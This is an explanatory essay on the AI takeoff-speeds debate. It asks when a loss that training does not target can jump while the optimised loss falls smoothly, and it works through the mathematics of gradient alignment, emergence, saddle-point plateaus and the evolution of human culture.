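# When one loss is optimised smoothly and another jumps

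## The argument and the terms it needs

Developers train a machine-learning system by repeatedly adjusting its internal settings to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly it does at some task. The system can also be scored on other tasks, but training does not act on those scores directly. So the loss its developers chose can fall steadily while the system's performance on another task stays flat for a long time and then changes abruptly. How often this happens matters to people who forecast AI, and the question grew out of a dispute about how suddenly very capable AI would arrive.

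Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined that dispute in 2018 with his essay "Takeoff speeds". Others had pointed to human evolution as a precedent for a sudden arrival, since humans acquired language and science within a few million years of splitting from the ancestors of chimpanzees. Christiano answered that natural selection had mostly not been optimising for those abilities. In a passage quoted at length in Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), he writes that evolution changes continuously on the narrow metric it optimises but "can change extremely rapidly on other metrics". He adds that people who build AI will be optimising for usefulness, so usefulness should rise more evenly. According to the Issawiki page *Changing selection pressures argument*, Ngo gave the argument that name.

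A reply by a writer using the name tristanm, *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, set the biology aside. Underneath it tristanm saw a more general claim about loss functions, which comes in three parts:

1. If you optimise a loss, that loss changes continuously.
2. Over the same period a different loss, measured on the same system, may jump.
3. If you had optimised that different loss directly, it would not have jumped.

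The optimised loss is the one that training directly reduces, and the second loss is the other one. Each of the three statements can be false while the other two are true. The optimised loss can stay flat for thousands of steps and then fall quickly. The second loss can follow the optimised loss down so closely that there is no jump. The second loss can also contain a steep drop that training would reach by any route, so optimising it directly would not make the decline smooth.

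Christiano's forecast depends on statement 3, because it concerns what happens when developers aim at the thing they want. To establish that statement, someone has to train on the second loss itself and see how it changes. Observing jumps in that loss while training on another is not enough, however often they occur. The forecast also assumes that developers can aim at usefulness or intelligence, but tristanm doubted this and expected them to keep using narrow proxies (measurable objectives that stand in for the one they want).

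### Losses, landscapes and small steps

Suppose a system has one adjustable number, or parameter, $w$, and its loss is $L(w) = (w-3)^2$. The loss is 9 at $w = 0$ and zero at $w = 3$, and its plot is a valley. With two parameters, the plot is a surface above a plane, with a height for every pair of settings. In general, the loss landscape is the loss seen as a height above every possible setting of the parameters. The same definition applies to large language models, although they have billions of parameters and nobody can draw the surface. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes the landscape of a neural network as non-convex, meaning it is not one simple bowl, and calls the success of ordinary training methods on it "surprising and counterintuitive".

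Both losses are functions of the same parameters. Training on the optimised loss traces a path through parameter space, and the history of the second loss is its value at each point along that path.

The usual way of choosing the path is gradient descent, which repeats one small step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, the gradient $\nabla L$ lists the slope of the loss in each parameter, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The gradient points in the steepest uphill direction, so subtracting it moves the system downhill. In the one-parameter example, starting at $w = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the slope is −6, so $w$ moves to 0.6 and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. The next step takes $w$ to 1.08 and the loss to about 3.69, and each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to the minimum.

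The method uses only the slope at the current point to calculate each step. As tristanm notes, it has no information about the landscape as a whole, so a cliff two steps ahead does not affect the current step. On a smooth surface, a small enough step changes the height only a little, which is the main argument for statement 1. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a continuous curve can still be very steep.

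Natural selection resembles gradient descent quite closely. Biologists work with fitness, which selection raises, where engineers work with loss, which training lowers, but that is only a change of sign. In the 1970s the biologist Russell Lande wrote the change in a population's average traits over a generation as

$$\Delta \bar z = G \, \nabla \ln \bar W$$

where $\bar z$ lists the average traits, $\bar W$ is average fitness, and $G$ records how much heritable variation each trait has and how the traits vary together. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls this equation "literally gradient ascent". Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits both processes into one formula, $\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$. The force $f$ is usually the slope, $M$ rescales the step, $b$ covers biases such as momentum, and $\xi$ is noise.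 In plain gradient descent $M$ is a fixed step size. In natural selection it is whatever variation the population happens to contain.

That difference matters for second losses. Selection cannot change a trait that has no heritable variation, however steep the slope. If two traits vary together, selection on one also changes the other. For example, if each trait has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5, selection on the first alone moves the second trait half as far as the first.

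A population also differs from a network in training because it is a cloud of points rather than a single point. Small populations drift at random, and the geneticist Sewall Wright argued that drift could carry them over flat stretches and through valleys where selection alone would leave them stuck. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes that worked well together, which is one reason Grimmer's derivation covers only asexual populations. The fitness landscape also changes with the environment, and Christiano's reading of human evolution partly depends on this. tristanm allowed for some of these differences, writing that evolution would follow the steepest direction only in an idealised case, with an enormous population able to vary in every parameter.

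### What counts as a jump

Christiano and tristanm both write of "continuous" change, and the word can mean at least three things.

Strictly, a function is discontinuous at a point if arbitrarily small changes in its input there can change its value by at least some fixed amount. Exact-match accuracy is discontinuous in this sense because each answer gets full marks or none, so a tiny change in the parameters can flip an answer from wrong to right. A training record can never show a strict discontinuity, because it lists values at separate steps and a continuous curve can pass through any such list. Whether there is a discontinuity depends on how the score is defined.

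Change can also be continuous but fast. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, uses "phase transition" loosely, for qualitative shifts in behaviour or internal structure, without assuming a strict break. The argument about losses needs an equally loose term, so a jump here means a change in a loss that is large compared with the loss's earlier rate of change and happens over a short stretch of training, scale or time.

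"Large compared with the earlier rate" can be made into a number. AI Impacts, a research group that has searched the history of technology for sudden advances, counts how many years of earlier progress arrived at once. The recipe in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* amounts to

$$D = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

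where $y$ is the metric, $t$ the date in years and $r$ the past rate of progress per year. In the group's own example a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year when a new invention took it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts treats ten years as substantial and a hundred as large, and it reserves the word "robust" for cases where a researcher judged that the new point clearly broke with an established trend and that the earlier data were not just noisy. By this standard the bump in computer chess in 2007, which AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses as an illustration, is small, at a bit over five years.

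Because the time elapsed is subtracted, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress all at once counts as zero. Dividing by the earlier rate causes more trouble, because if a metric has hardly moved, almost any improvement counts as a vast number of years of progress, and if it starts from zero the result is infinite. AI Impacts sets the zero cases aside, giving the example of the number of Xootr scooters in the world, which presumably went from none to one on the first day of production. A second loss on a long plateau (a stretch in which it hardly changes) comes close to the same problem, so it helps to check how far the loss fell as well as how many years of progress the fall represents.

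### One series on three axes

Whether a curve looks abrupt also depends on the graph's horizontal axis. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models grows by a factor of five each year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Suppose a developer keeps to that pace by training a model of fixed size each year for five times as many steps as the year before. The second loss is the share of test questions the model fails, and it falls by one percentage point for every 100 steps.

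| Year | Training steps | Log₁₀ of compute (one step = one unit) | Questions failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1.2 | 99.84% |
| 1 | 80 | 1.9 | 99.2% |
| 2 | 400 | 2.6 | 96% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 3.3 | 80% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 4.0 | 0% |

This is a straight line when plotted against training steps. Researchers usually plot scale as the logarithm of compute, and on that axis the curve is nearly flat at first and then drops 80 points in the last interval. The curve has the same shape when plotted against calendar time, because compute grows by a constant factor each year. But an engineer watching the final run hour by hour would see a steady decline, because steps accumulate at a constant rate within a run.

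The AI Impacts measure has the same problem. A straight line fitted to the first four years gives average progress of 6.6 points a year. At that rate the last 80 points would take about 12 years, so the discontinuity is about 11 years. But the share of questions passed (0.16%, 0.8%, 4%, 20%, 100%) grows exactly fivefold every year, so the discontinuity is zero against an exponential trend. AI Impacts leans towards exponential trends in ambiguous cases and would probably report no discontinuity.

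Scoring can also make progress look abrupt. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a score rising smoothly with the logarithm of scale looks like a leap from 0 to 1 once someone applies a threshold. If the developer here counts a model as competent only when it passes 90% of the questions, the recorded results are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.

Some jumps remain after these checks. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) examined BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, and found that an internal pattern tracking grammatical structure appeared abruptly during training, followed by a gain on a grammar test. The optimiser might simply have started changing the weights more at each step, so that ordinary learning took fewer steps. To test this, the researchers plotted the same results against the size of the network's weights, their distance from the random starting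 point, and the approximate length of the path they had travelled. They also replaced right-or-wrong accuracy with continuous scores. The transitions stayed abrupt each time. This is decent evidence of a real change in how fast the model was learning, although the researchers allow that other training settings might have removed it.

### Why forecasters care, and tristanm's doubt

Forecasters mostly extend trends, which works when the thing they care about moves with the trend they can see. If the optimised loss falls smoothly but the ability that matters is measured by a second loss that jumps, the trend gives no warning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), specific capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, which makes planning difficult, though researchers disagree about how unpredictable these capabilities are. Barez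 and colleagues conclude that testing a half-trained model offers limited assurance about the finished one. Internal warning signs might help, but nearly all the ones they surveyed came from researchers who looked back through a completed run, already knowing what had formed.

Recognising a change after it has happened also takes time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) simulated a sudden doubling in the growth rate of AI capabilities and tested how soon it could be detected from benchmark scores. An eightfold increase in noise made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The simulated change was in the rate of growth and was not a single jump, but a forecaster with noisy scores has a similar problem in both cases. AI Impacts' list of what is at stake includes one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage and a single deployment that matters more than all the others.

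None of this shows that jumps are common. tristanm accepted that the situation in the three statements is "certainly possible" and that examples are fairly easy to invent, but asked, "But is this situation actually likely?" tristanm thought the answer depends on what loss landscapes look like in practice and how the optimiser moves through them. Suspecting that steepest descent is more likely than random wandering to go over cliffs, tristanm took the speed of human evolution as weak evidence for sudden progress in AI, whereas Christiano had taken it as hardly any evidence. Choosing between these views would require knowing how the path that selection for fitness takes across the landscape of intelligence differs from the path that selection for intelligence would take, and tristanm did not think anyone knew much about this.

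## How a second loss can jump: the mathematics

Whether a second loss jumps depends on how its surface lies against the surface that training descends. Write $f$ for the optimised loss and $g$ for the second loss. In an idealised version of gradient descent, the steps are so small that the parameters move continuously, with velocity $-\nabla f$. The chain rule of calculus then gives the speed at which each loss changes:

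$$\frac{df}{dt} = -|\nabla f|^2, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\nabla g \cdot \nabla f$$

Dividing one by the other gives the change in $g$ per unit change in $f$:

$$\frac{dg}{df} = \frac{\nabla g \cdot \nabla f}{|\nabla f|^2} = \frac{|\nabla g|}{|\nabla f|}\cos\varphi$$

The first factor on the right compares how steep the two losses are. The second is the cosine of the angle $\varphi$ between their gradients, which measures gradient alignment. It is 1 when both losses fall fastest in the same direction, 0 when the directions are at right angles, and negative when improving $f$ makes $g$ worse.

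Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state the core of this relation for language models in *Nexus*. A small gradient step of size $\gamma$ on the loss $f$ from pretraining (the first stage of training, on a huge body of text) lowers the loss $g$ on a later task by $\gamma\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla g$, up to terms of order $\gamma^2$. The same step lowers the pretraining loss by $\gamma|\nabla f|^2$, and dividing gives the ratio above. In one of their models, the cosine between pretraining text and unfamiliar text was about 0.22.

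Suppose that at some point $\nabla f = (0.1,\ 0)$ and $\nabla g = (3,\ 4)$. The gradients have lengths 0.1 and 5, a ratio of 50, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. A small gradient descent step on $f$ therefore changes $g$ about $50 \times 0.6 = 30$ times as much as $f$. If $f$ falls by 0.01, $g$ falls by about 0.3. In general, $g$ changes much more than $f$ where $f$ is nearly flat, $g$ is steep, and the two gradients are not close to perpendicular.

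$g$ jumps when plotted against $f$ only if the ratio of their changes rises during training. A large constant ratio isn't enough, because if $g$ always moved 30 times as much as $f$, its curve would have the same shape as that of $f$, scaled by 30. For a jump to appear against training steps, the product $|\nabla g||\nabla f|\cos\varphi$ has to rise. A flat stretch of $f$ makes that harder because the parameters move slowly there.

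If both losses are smooth, $g$ cannot break in the strict sense along this path. It can only change fast, and there is a limit on how fast. The parameters move at speed $|\nabla f|$, and the square of that speed is the rate at which $f$ falls. So if $f$ falls by $\Delta f$ over a time $T$, the path is at most $\sqrt{T\,\Delta f}$ long, and if the slope of $g$ never exceeds $G$,

$$|\Delta g| \le G\sqrt{T\,\Delta f}$$

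With $G = 5$, $T = 1$ and $\Delta f = 0.01$, the limit is 0.5. The example above reaches 0.3 because its cosine is 0.6. A big change in $g$ during a tiny change in $f$ therefore needs either a steep $g$ or a long time. A change that takes a long time is a drift, so a jump needs a steep $g$.

The matrix $M$ in Frank's formula describes how natural selection and most practical optimisers rescale the step. The ratio then becomes $(\nabla g\cdot M\nabla f)/(\nabla f\cdot M\nabla f)$, so $g$ can change even when the gradients are perpendicular. For example, when selection acts on only one of two correlated traits, the other changes too.

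This can produce a jump in at least four ways, which differ in what happens when someone trains on $g$ directly.

### Scores that need every step to be right

A language model writes in tokens, chunks of text about as long as a short word. Let $p$ be the probability that it gets a token right, and suppose training lowers the per-token loss $f = -\ln p$. Suppose also that a test gives credit only when all 30 tokens of an answer are correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, the model passes with probability $p^{30}$.

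| Per-token accuracy | Expected wrong tokens out of 30 | Exact match on 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.97 | 0.9 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

Both scores describe the same answers, but as accuracy rises, the count of wrong tokens falls in a straight line while exact match stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this formula to argue that researchers' choice of score creates many apparent leaps in skill. They concede that errors are not really independent, but found that the approximation matches the shape of the reported leaps. Their explanation probably does not cover every case, since *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tipping points that remain under continuous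 scores.

The second loss here is the failure rate $g = 1 - e^{-30f}$. By the chain rule, its gradient is the gradient of $f$ multiplied by $dg/df = 30e^{-30f}$. This factor is about 0.00001 when $p$ is 0.6, 1.3 when $p$ is 0.90 and 22 when $p$ is 0.99. The two gradients point in the same direction throughout, so the jump comes entirely from $g$ getting steeper as $f$ falls.

The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ask how many steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run falls below one half. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, this horizon is $\ln 0.5/\ln p$, rounded up, which gives 7 steps at $p = 0.90$, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. A model completes a task eight times as long as its horizon 0.4% of the time. Once the horizon has doubled three times, the model completes the same task half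 the time.

The formula assumes that accuracy is constant and that the model never repairs a mistake. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running sum and supplied every instruction, accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models that saw their own earlier errors made more of them. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. So the formula gives the general shape but is not reliable for the exact length.

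Training directly on exact match produces a long plateau followed by a rapid rise in accuracy. Suppose a single parameter $z$ sets the per-token accuracy through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and training starts at $p = 0.5$. Gradient descent on the per-token loss reaches 0.90 after about 10 units of training time and 0.99 after about 103. Gradient descent on the failure rate $1 - p^{30}$ takes about five million units to reach 0.90, then only nine more to reach 0.99. Early progress is so slow because the slope of $p^{30}$ is proportional to $p^{30}$ itself, which starts at about one in a billion.

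Statement 3 is badly wrong here. Training on $g$ alone gives a much sharper jump than training on $f$. If the score is strictly right or wrong for a fixed output, its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot use it. The remedy is to optimise a graded version of the same goal, such as the negative logarithm of $p^{30}$. This equals $30f$, the per-token loss multiplied by 30.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves something close to this for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives rewards. The task is to apply a list of operations in order. A simplified transformer (the type of network behind most language models) already knows how to do each operation and only has to learn which one comes next. When only the final answer is rewarded, it can learn short lists, but beyond a critical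 length the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small. Step-by-step supervision still works beyond that length.

They also show how to make the jump less abrupt while keeping the all-or-nothing reward. If the training problems come in many lengths, each only a modest multiple of the one before, progress on shorter problems makes slightly longer ones learnable, and performance improves steadily. If the lengths are far apart, performance stalls and then jumps. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of various lengths. A developer who can score only the final answer may therefore still get smooth progress if the training set has enough intermediate problems.

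### A switch between two solutions

Suppose two strategies for a task both improve with more of a resource $s$, such as memory or computing power. Strategy A has loss $2.0 - 0.1s$ and strategy B has loss $3.0 - 0.3s$. A is better until $s = 5$, where both losses are 1.5, and B is better after that.

Always using the better strategy gives a loss of 1.51 at $s = 4.9$ and 1.47 at $s = 5.1$. If the second loss $g$ is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, it jumps from 0.9 to 0.1 at $s = 5$. This is a discontinuity in the strict sense, however finely the resource varies. It does not contradict the limit on smooth losses, because that limit applies to a single system moving along one path. Here the best system is chosen separately for each value of $s$, and the systems on either side of the crossing may be far apart.

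At the switch, the slope of the optimised loss changes from −0.1 to −0.3, so the loss falls three times as fast. This change happens at the same value of $s$ as the jump in the second loss, so it gives no advance warning.

The general result is the maximum theorem, which the mathematician Claude Berge proved in 1959. Suppose that the loss depends continuously on both the design and the resource, and that the set of available designs is compact (for designs described by a finite list of numbers, this means closed and bounded) and changes continuously with the resource. Then the lowest achievable loss is a continuous function of the resource. The best design may not change continuously, because two designs can tie for best at one value of the resource and only one of them remain best just past it. If only one design is best at every value of the resource, as when the loss is a single bowl,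 then that design moves continuously, and so does every continuous $g$ measured on it. A jump of this kind therefore requires a tie between designs that are some distance apart.

Physicists call the analogous event a first-order phase transition. Water and ice each have a free energy, a quantity that matter tends to minimise, and the two are equal at the freezing point. As the temperature crosses that point, the lowest free energy changes continuously but the density jumps. Zhao applies this idea to neural networks, where one minimum corresponds to a solution that memorises its training examples and another to a solution that generalises. As training smoothly changes the effective landscape, the dominant minimum can switch abruptly.

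Gradient descent does not make this switch on time, since it cannot see the other valley. Take

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{4}x^4 - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - h(x+1)$$

which has valleys near $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. They are equally deep at $h = 0$, and raising $h$ deepens the right-hand valley faster. A system that follows the slope from the left valley stays there until $h$ reaches about 0.385, when the ridge between the valleys disappears. By then $f$ has slipped from −0.25 to −0.30. The system then slides across to $x = 1.15$, and $f$ drops to −1.05. So a local optimiser switches late, and when it does the optimised loss jumps as well. To get a smooth $f$ with a leaping $g$, something has to compare distant solutions, for instance developers who train many models and keep the best, or buyers who choose among finished products.

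Berge's theorem also gives the best mathematical support for statement 3, because it applies to $g$ as well as to $f$. If $g$ is continuous and someone finds its true minimum at each level of the resource, that minimum cannot jump. In the example, they would pick strategy B from the start, and $g$ would be 0.1 throughout. But this is not enough for Christiano's forecast, because real searches often miss the true minimum, a continuous curve can still be steep, and the set of available designs can change abruptly. If strategy B needs five units of memory to run, someone minimising $g$ gets 0.9 below five units and 0.1 from five units on.

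### Leaving a saddle point

At a saddle point the slope is zero although some direction leads down. Training that starts close to one moves very slowly at first. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out what happens next for a linear network with two layers of weights. Under suitable starting conditions the problem splits into separate parts, each governed by two numbers that the network multiplies together. Take ten such parts:

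$$f = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{10}(u_i v_i - c_i)^2, \qquad c_i = \frac{1}{i}$$

The network has learned part $i$ once the product $a_i = u_i v_i$ reaches its target $c_i$. If all the $u_i$ and $v_i$ were zero, every slope would be zero, because the slope in $u_i$ is proportional to $v_i$ and the other way round. Start them all at 0.0001 instead, so that each product is $10^{-8}$. While the two factors are equal, gradient descent gives

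$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = 2a_i(c_i - a_i), \qquad a_i(t) = \frac{c_i}{1 + (c_i/a_i(0) - 1)\,e^{-2c_i t}}$$

The product grows exponentially from the beginning, but for a long time it is too small to affect the loss. Then it rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off at its target. It reaches half its target at roughly $\ln(c_i/a_i(0))/(2c_i)$ and takes $\ln 9/c_i$ to go from 10% to 90%. The first part makes this climb between about $t = 8$ and $t = 10$. The tenth, whose target is a tenth as large, makes it between about $t = 70$ and $t = 92$. A smaller starting value delays the rise without changing how long it takes, so the rise looks more sudden compared with the wait before it.

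Let $g$ be the error on the tenth part alone, as a share of its starting value.

| Time | $f$, share remaining | $g$, share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 37% | 100% |
| 20 | 19% | 100% |
| 40 | 6.7% | 99.9% |
| 60 | 2.1% | 97% |
| 70 | 0.9% | 80% |
| 80 | 0.2% | 28% |
| 90 | 0.01% | 2% |

The tenth part accounts for only 0.6% of the loss that training removes, so its fall barely shows in the total, $f$. But $f$ does drop steeply around $t = 9$, because the first part accounts for 65% of the loss. After that, the falls get smaller and wider and overlap, so $f$ decreases smoothly.

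In this example, the jump comes mainly from a rise in the cosine between the gradients of $f$ and $g$. Only two of the twenty parameters matter for $g$, and at first the other eighteen supply almost all of the slope of $f$. The cosine is still 0.17 at $t = 60$. By $t = 80$, most of the other parts have finished, and the cosine is 0.89.

The total loss becomes smoother as the number of parts grows. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), the $k$-th skill appears in the data with frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If the network learns the skills one at a time, learning the $k$-th removes about $\alpha/k$ of the remaining loss. For $\alpha = 1$, the hundredth skill removes about 1%, which would be hard to spot in a noisy training curve. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for a two-layer nonlinear network in *Emergence and scaling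 laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. The network learns each component of the target abruptly, at a different time, and the total loss follows a smooth power law. If the $p$-th component has strength proportional to $1/p$, the network learns it at a time proportional to $p$, and the total loss falls as $1/t$ until the network's limited size stops the decline. The proof assumes random Gaussian inputs and orthogonal components, so it shows that the mechanism is possible in a nonlinear network, but not that it is common.

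Some evidence of the same thing comes from trained models. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the change in loss by individual example and by direction in parameter space, then grouped examples whose curves bent at the same time. Averaging the loss over all the data hides these bends. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, the ordinary loss curves of single examples separated the digit positions, but only the curves split by direction also revealed the skill of carrying a digit. They also found interpretable groups in English text.

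Not every network learns in stages like this. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) show that when a deep network outputs a single number, the features of the target leave the first saddle together, in proportions fixed in advance. They also show that the wait depends on how many layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$. With two such layers, the wait grows like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, as in the toy example, and with three it grows like $1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, these are about 9 and 10,000, ignoring constants that depend on the problem. The total depth of the network affects only the constants.

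If we train on $g$ alone, by deleting the other nine terms from $f$, the tenth product's curve does not change, because its equation contains nothing from the other parts. It still stays near zero until about $t = 70$ and finishes at about $t = 92$. Training directly on the second loss does not make it fall any sooner, so statement 3 is false.

This also happens outside linear networks. Ren and colleagues describe earlier results for a network with only one component to learn. Its loss stays on a plateau through a long search and then falls quickly. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an agent that learns to reach a goal. The agent's regret, the gap between its performance and the best possible, stayed level for long periods while it used an inferior strategy, then dropped rapidly when it found a better one. Regret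 measures performance on the agent's training objective, so this is a jump in the optimised loss.

Changing the parameters or the starting point does remove the jump in the toy example. If a single weight $w_i$ replaces each product $u_i v_i$, the weight starts approaching its target immediately and the plateau disappears, even though the loss still has the same targets. Starting the products at 0.01 also removes the jump for the tenth part, which is then 10% learned at the outset. The jump comes from how the network represents the solution, and changing only the objective doesn't change that representation.

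### A change in what training rewards

So far $f$ has been fixed or has varied only with a resource, but it can also start to reward something new. Let a trait $y$ range from 0 to 1. Each unit of $y$ has a drawback that adds 1 to $f$ and a benefit that subtracts $b$, so $f = (1-b)y$. The second loss is $g = 1 - y$, which is low when the trait is well developed.

While $b$ is 0.9, the trait's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and training holds it at zero. If conditions change and $b$ rises to 1.1, the slope of $f$ goes from 0.1 to −0.1. The cosine changes sign, so the ratio in the chain-rule relation goes from −10 to 10. The trait now grows at 0.1 per unit of time and reaches its maximum after ten units. Over those ten units, $g$ falls from 1 to 0, while $f$ falls by only 0.1. If the trait had been at zero for a thousand units beforehand, an observer who measured only $g$ would see a long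 plateau and then a sudden drop.

How sudden the change is depends on how far the benefit $b$ exceeds 1. If $b$ settles at 1.01, the same change takes a hundred units. A gradual shift in rewards can still produce a fairly abrupt response, because the direction of the response depends on the sign of $1-b$, which flips at one point however slowly $b$ moves. Christiano's account of human evolution mostly relies on a change of this kind, in which selection came to favour abilities it had hardly rewarded before.

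Training on $g$ alone removes this jump. The slope of $g$ is −1 for every $b$, so the trait immediately starts to grow at a constant rate and reaches its maximum after one unit of time. Statement 3 is true here for the reason Christiano gives, that nothing had been pushing on the trait before. It would be false if the trait also had to grow from a product of two tiny factors, as in the saddle example, because the plateau would remain after the reward was in place.

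## Human evolution: selection for fitness and the rise of culture

The human and chimpanzee lineages split 5 to 7 million years ago. The two species still share almost all their DNA, and a human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Yet humans number about 8 billion and have science, cities and nuclear reactors, while chimpanzees number at most a few hundred thousand and make simple tools out of sticks. Some people who expect AI to become powerful very suddenly infer that a small change in the design of a mind can make an enormous difference to its abilities. If so, a modest change in design, or a few times more computing power, might turn an AI system of little practical use into an overwhelmingly capable one.

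Here the optimised loss is negative fitness, and the second loss is a lack of technological and cultural ability. We discuss the ability itself because that is simpler, so a jump here means a sudden rise in ability.

### Christiano's answer

Christiano accepts that the rise was fast but explains it by what natural selection favoured. In a passage quoted in Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he argues that a chimpanzee's success depends very little on designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so selection did little to improve those skills. It would not be surprising if a simple change made chimpanzees much better at them, because selection had not already made the easy improvements.

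As a species and its environment change, a skill that hardly affected survival can become valuable, and selection then starts to improve it. Selection does not act on future benefits, so even a skill that would be enormously valuable to an animal's distant descendants may go unrewarded for a long time. Selection also acts mostly on individuals, who, Christiano writes, "barely benefit at all from passing knowledge on to the next generation", however much their group gains.

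AI developers, by contrast, will be trying to build useful systems all along. If they take each improvement in usefulness as it becomes available, no large stock of easy improvements can build up. Christiano concedes that individual training runs often start to reward something new partway through, but he does not expect the machine-learning community as a whole to shift in this way.

### Why other animals have so little culture

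This answer assumes that other animals could have evolved much more culture if selection had favoured it. Ngo is not sure they could. He thinks chimpanzees have good general cognitive and social skills but lack language, imitation and teaching. He gives 45% credence to the idea that this is mainly because selection did not favour those skills directly, which is the explanation Christiano needs. He gives 40% to the idea that advanced cultural skills are not much use until an animal's other abilities are close to human, and 15% to the idea that such skills are too complex to evolve before then.

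The argument that culture was nearly useless at first rests on how long copied skills last. Suppose one learner in each generation copies a skill correctly with probability $p$. The skill then lasts $1/(1-p)$ generations on average, or 2 generations at 50% accuracy, 2.2 at 55%, 10 at 90% and 20 at 95%. Raising accuracy by five percentage points therefore barely extends a skill's life among poor copiers but doubles it among good ones. Ngo takes this point from Lewis and Laland's *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (2012), which found that accurate copying mattered more than modifying or combining skills, and that new inventions hardly mattered.

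One of Ngo's readers objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. A group might be able to pass on fishing long before house-building. Each skill could then take off abruptly while the number of skills in the group rose smoothly, just as the total loss can fall smoothly while a network learns each component suddenly. Ngo accepted the point but thought accurate copying would matter more where some skills are prerequisites for others.

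Simulations give some support to both sides. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations that already learn a lot from each other evolve large brains and rely on social learning under a wide range of conditions once copying accuracy exceeds 85%. The researchers think it more plausible that populations start out learning mostly alone, in which case the threshold is close to 100%. They acknowledge that they designed the model to disfavour social learning, which may exaggerate the threshold. They also relate their results to earlier models with a fitness valley, in which the first moves towards relying on others make an animal worse off. A fitness valley would support Christiano's argument, since selection for fitness would keep a population out of the valley, while a breeder selecting for culture could push it across. But a copying threshold would weaken his argument, because the breeder's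 animals would also accumulate little culture until they reached it. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) suggests that accurate copying may need stricter or rarer conditions than social learning in general, which could explain why so many species have culture but so few build on it.

Ngo thinks selection might have neglected culture because communication depends on both the speaker and the listener. A better speaker gains nothing if nobody can understand, and the same goes for a better listener. Suppose the benefit of communicating is $uv$, where $u$ is skill at speaking and $v$ is skill at listening. If both are 0.01, raising $u$ by 0.01 adds 0.0001. If $v$ is 0.5 instead, the same improvement adds 0.005, which is fifty times as much.

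This is the same kind of product of two small factors that caused the plateau at a saddle point. That plateau remained when training targeted the second loss directly. So although Ngo considers this explanation the most favourable to Christiano, it does not clearly support statement 3 (that optimising the second loss directly would make it change smoothly). A breeder who rewarded only successful communication would also wait a long time for results, but could get them sooner by rewarding attempts at speech and signs of attention separately.

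Speakers can also lie, and listeners may not reciprocate. Ngo points out that animals have evolved many kinds of altruism despite such problems, often starting among relatives, so it is odd that early forms of culture didn't evolve in the same way if they were so useful. Still, he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

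### Whether developers would miss something similar

Ngo turns the dispute into two questions. He estimates a 50% chance that some simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue every simple yet powerful change to their AIs. If Christiano's argument needs both to be true and they are independent, it has a 15% chance of working, though Ngo does not draw that conclusion. He describes the estimates as very rough and says he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the argument covers only a few of the relevant considerations.

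Ngo's low figure for developers comes partly from history. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early form of them in *Perceptrons*. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it could greatly increase a chimpanzee's fitness. Christiano could reply that sudden advances are rare in technology even when a field has overlooked a big idea. But Ngo thinks AI may be different because computing power is growing so quickly. If an idea is more useful with more computing power, finding it late produces a bigger jump.

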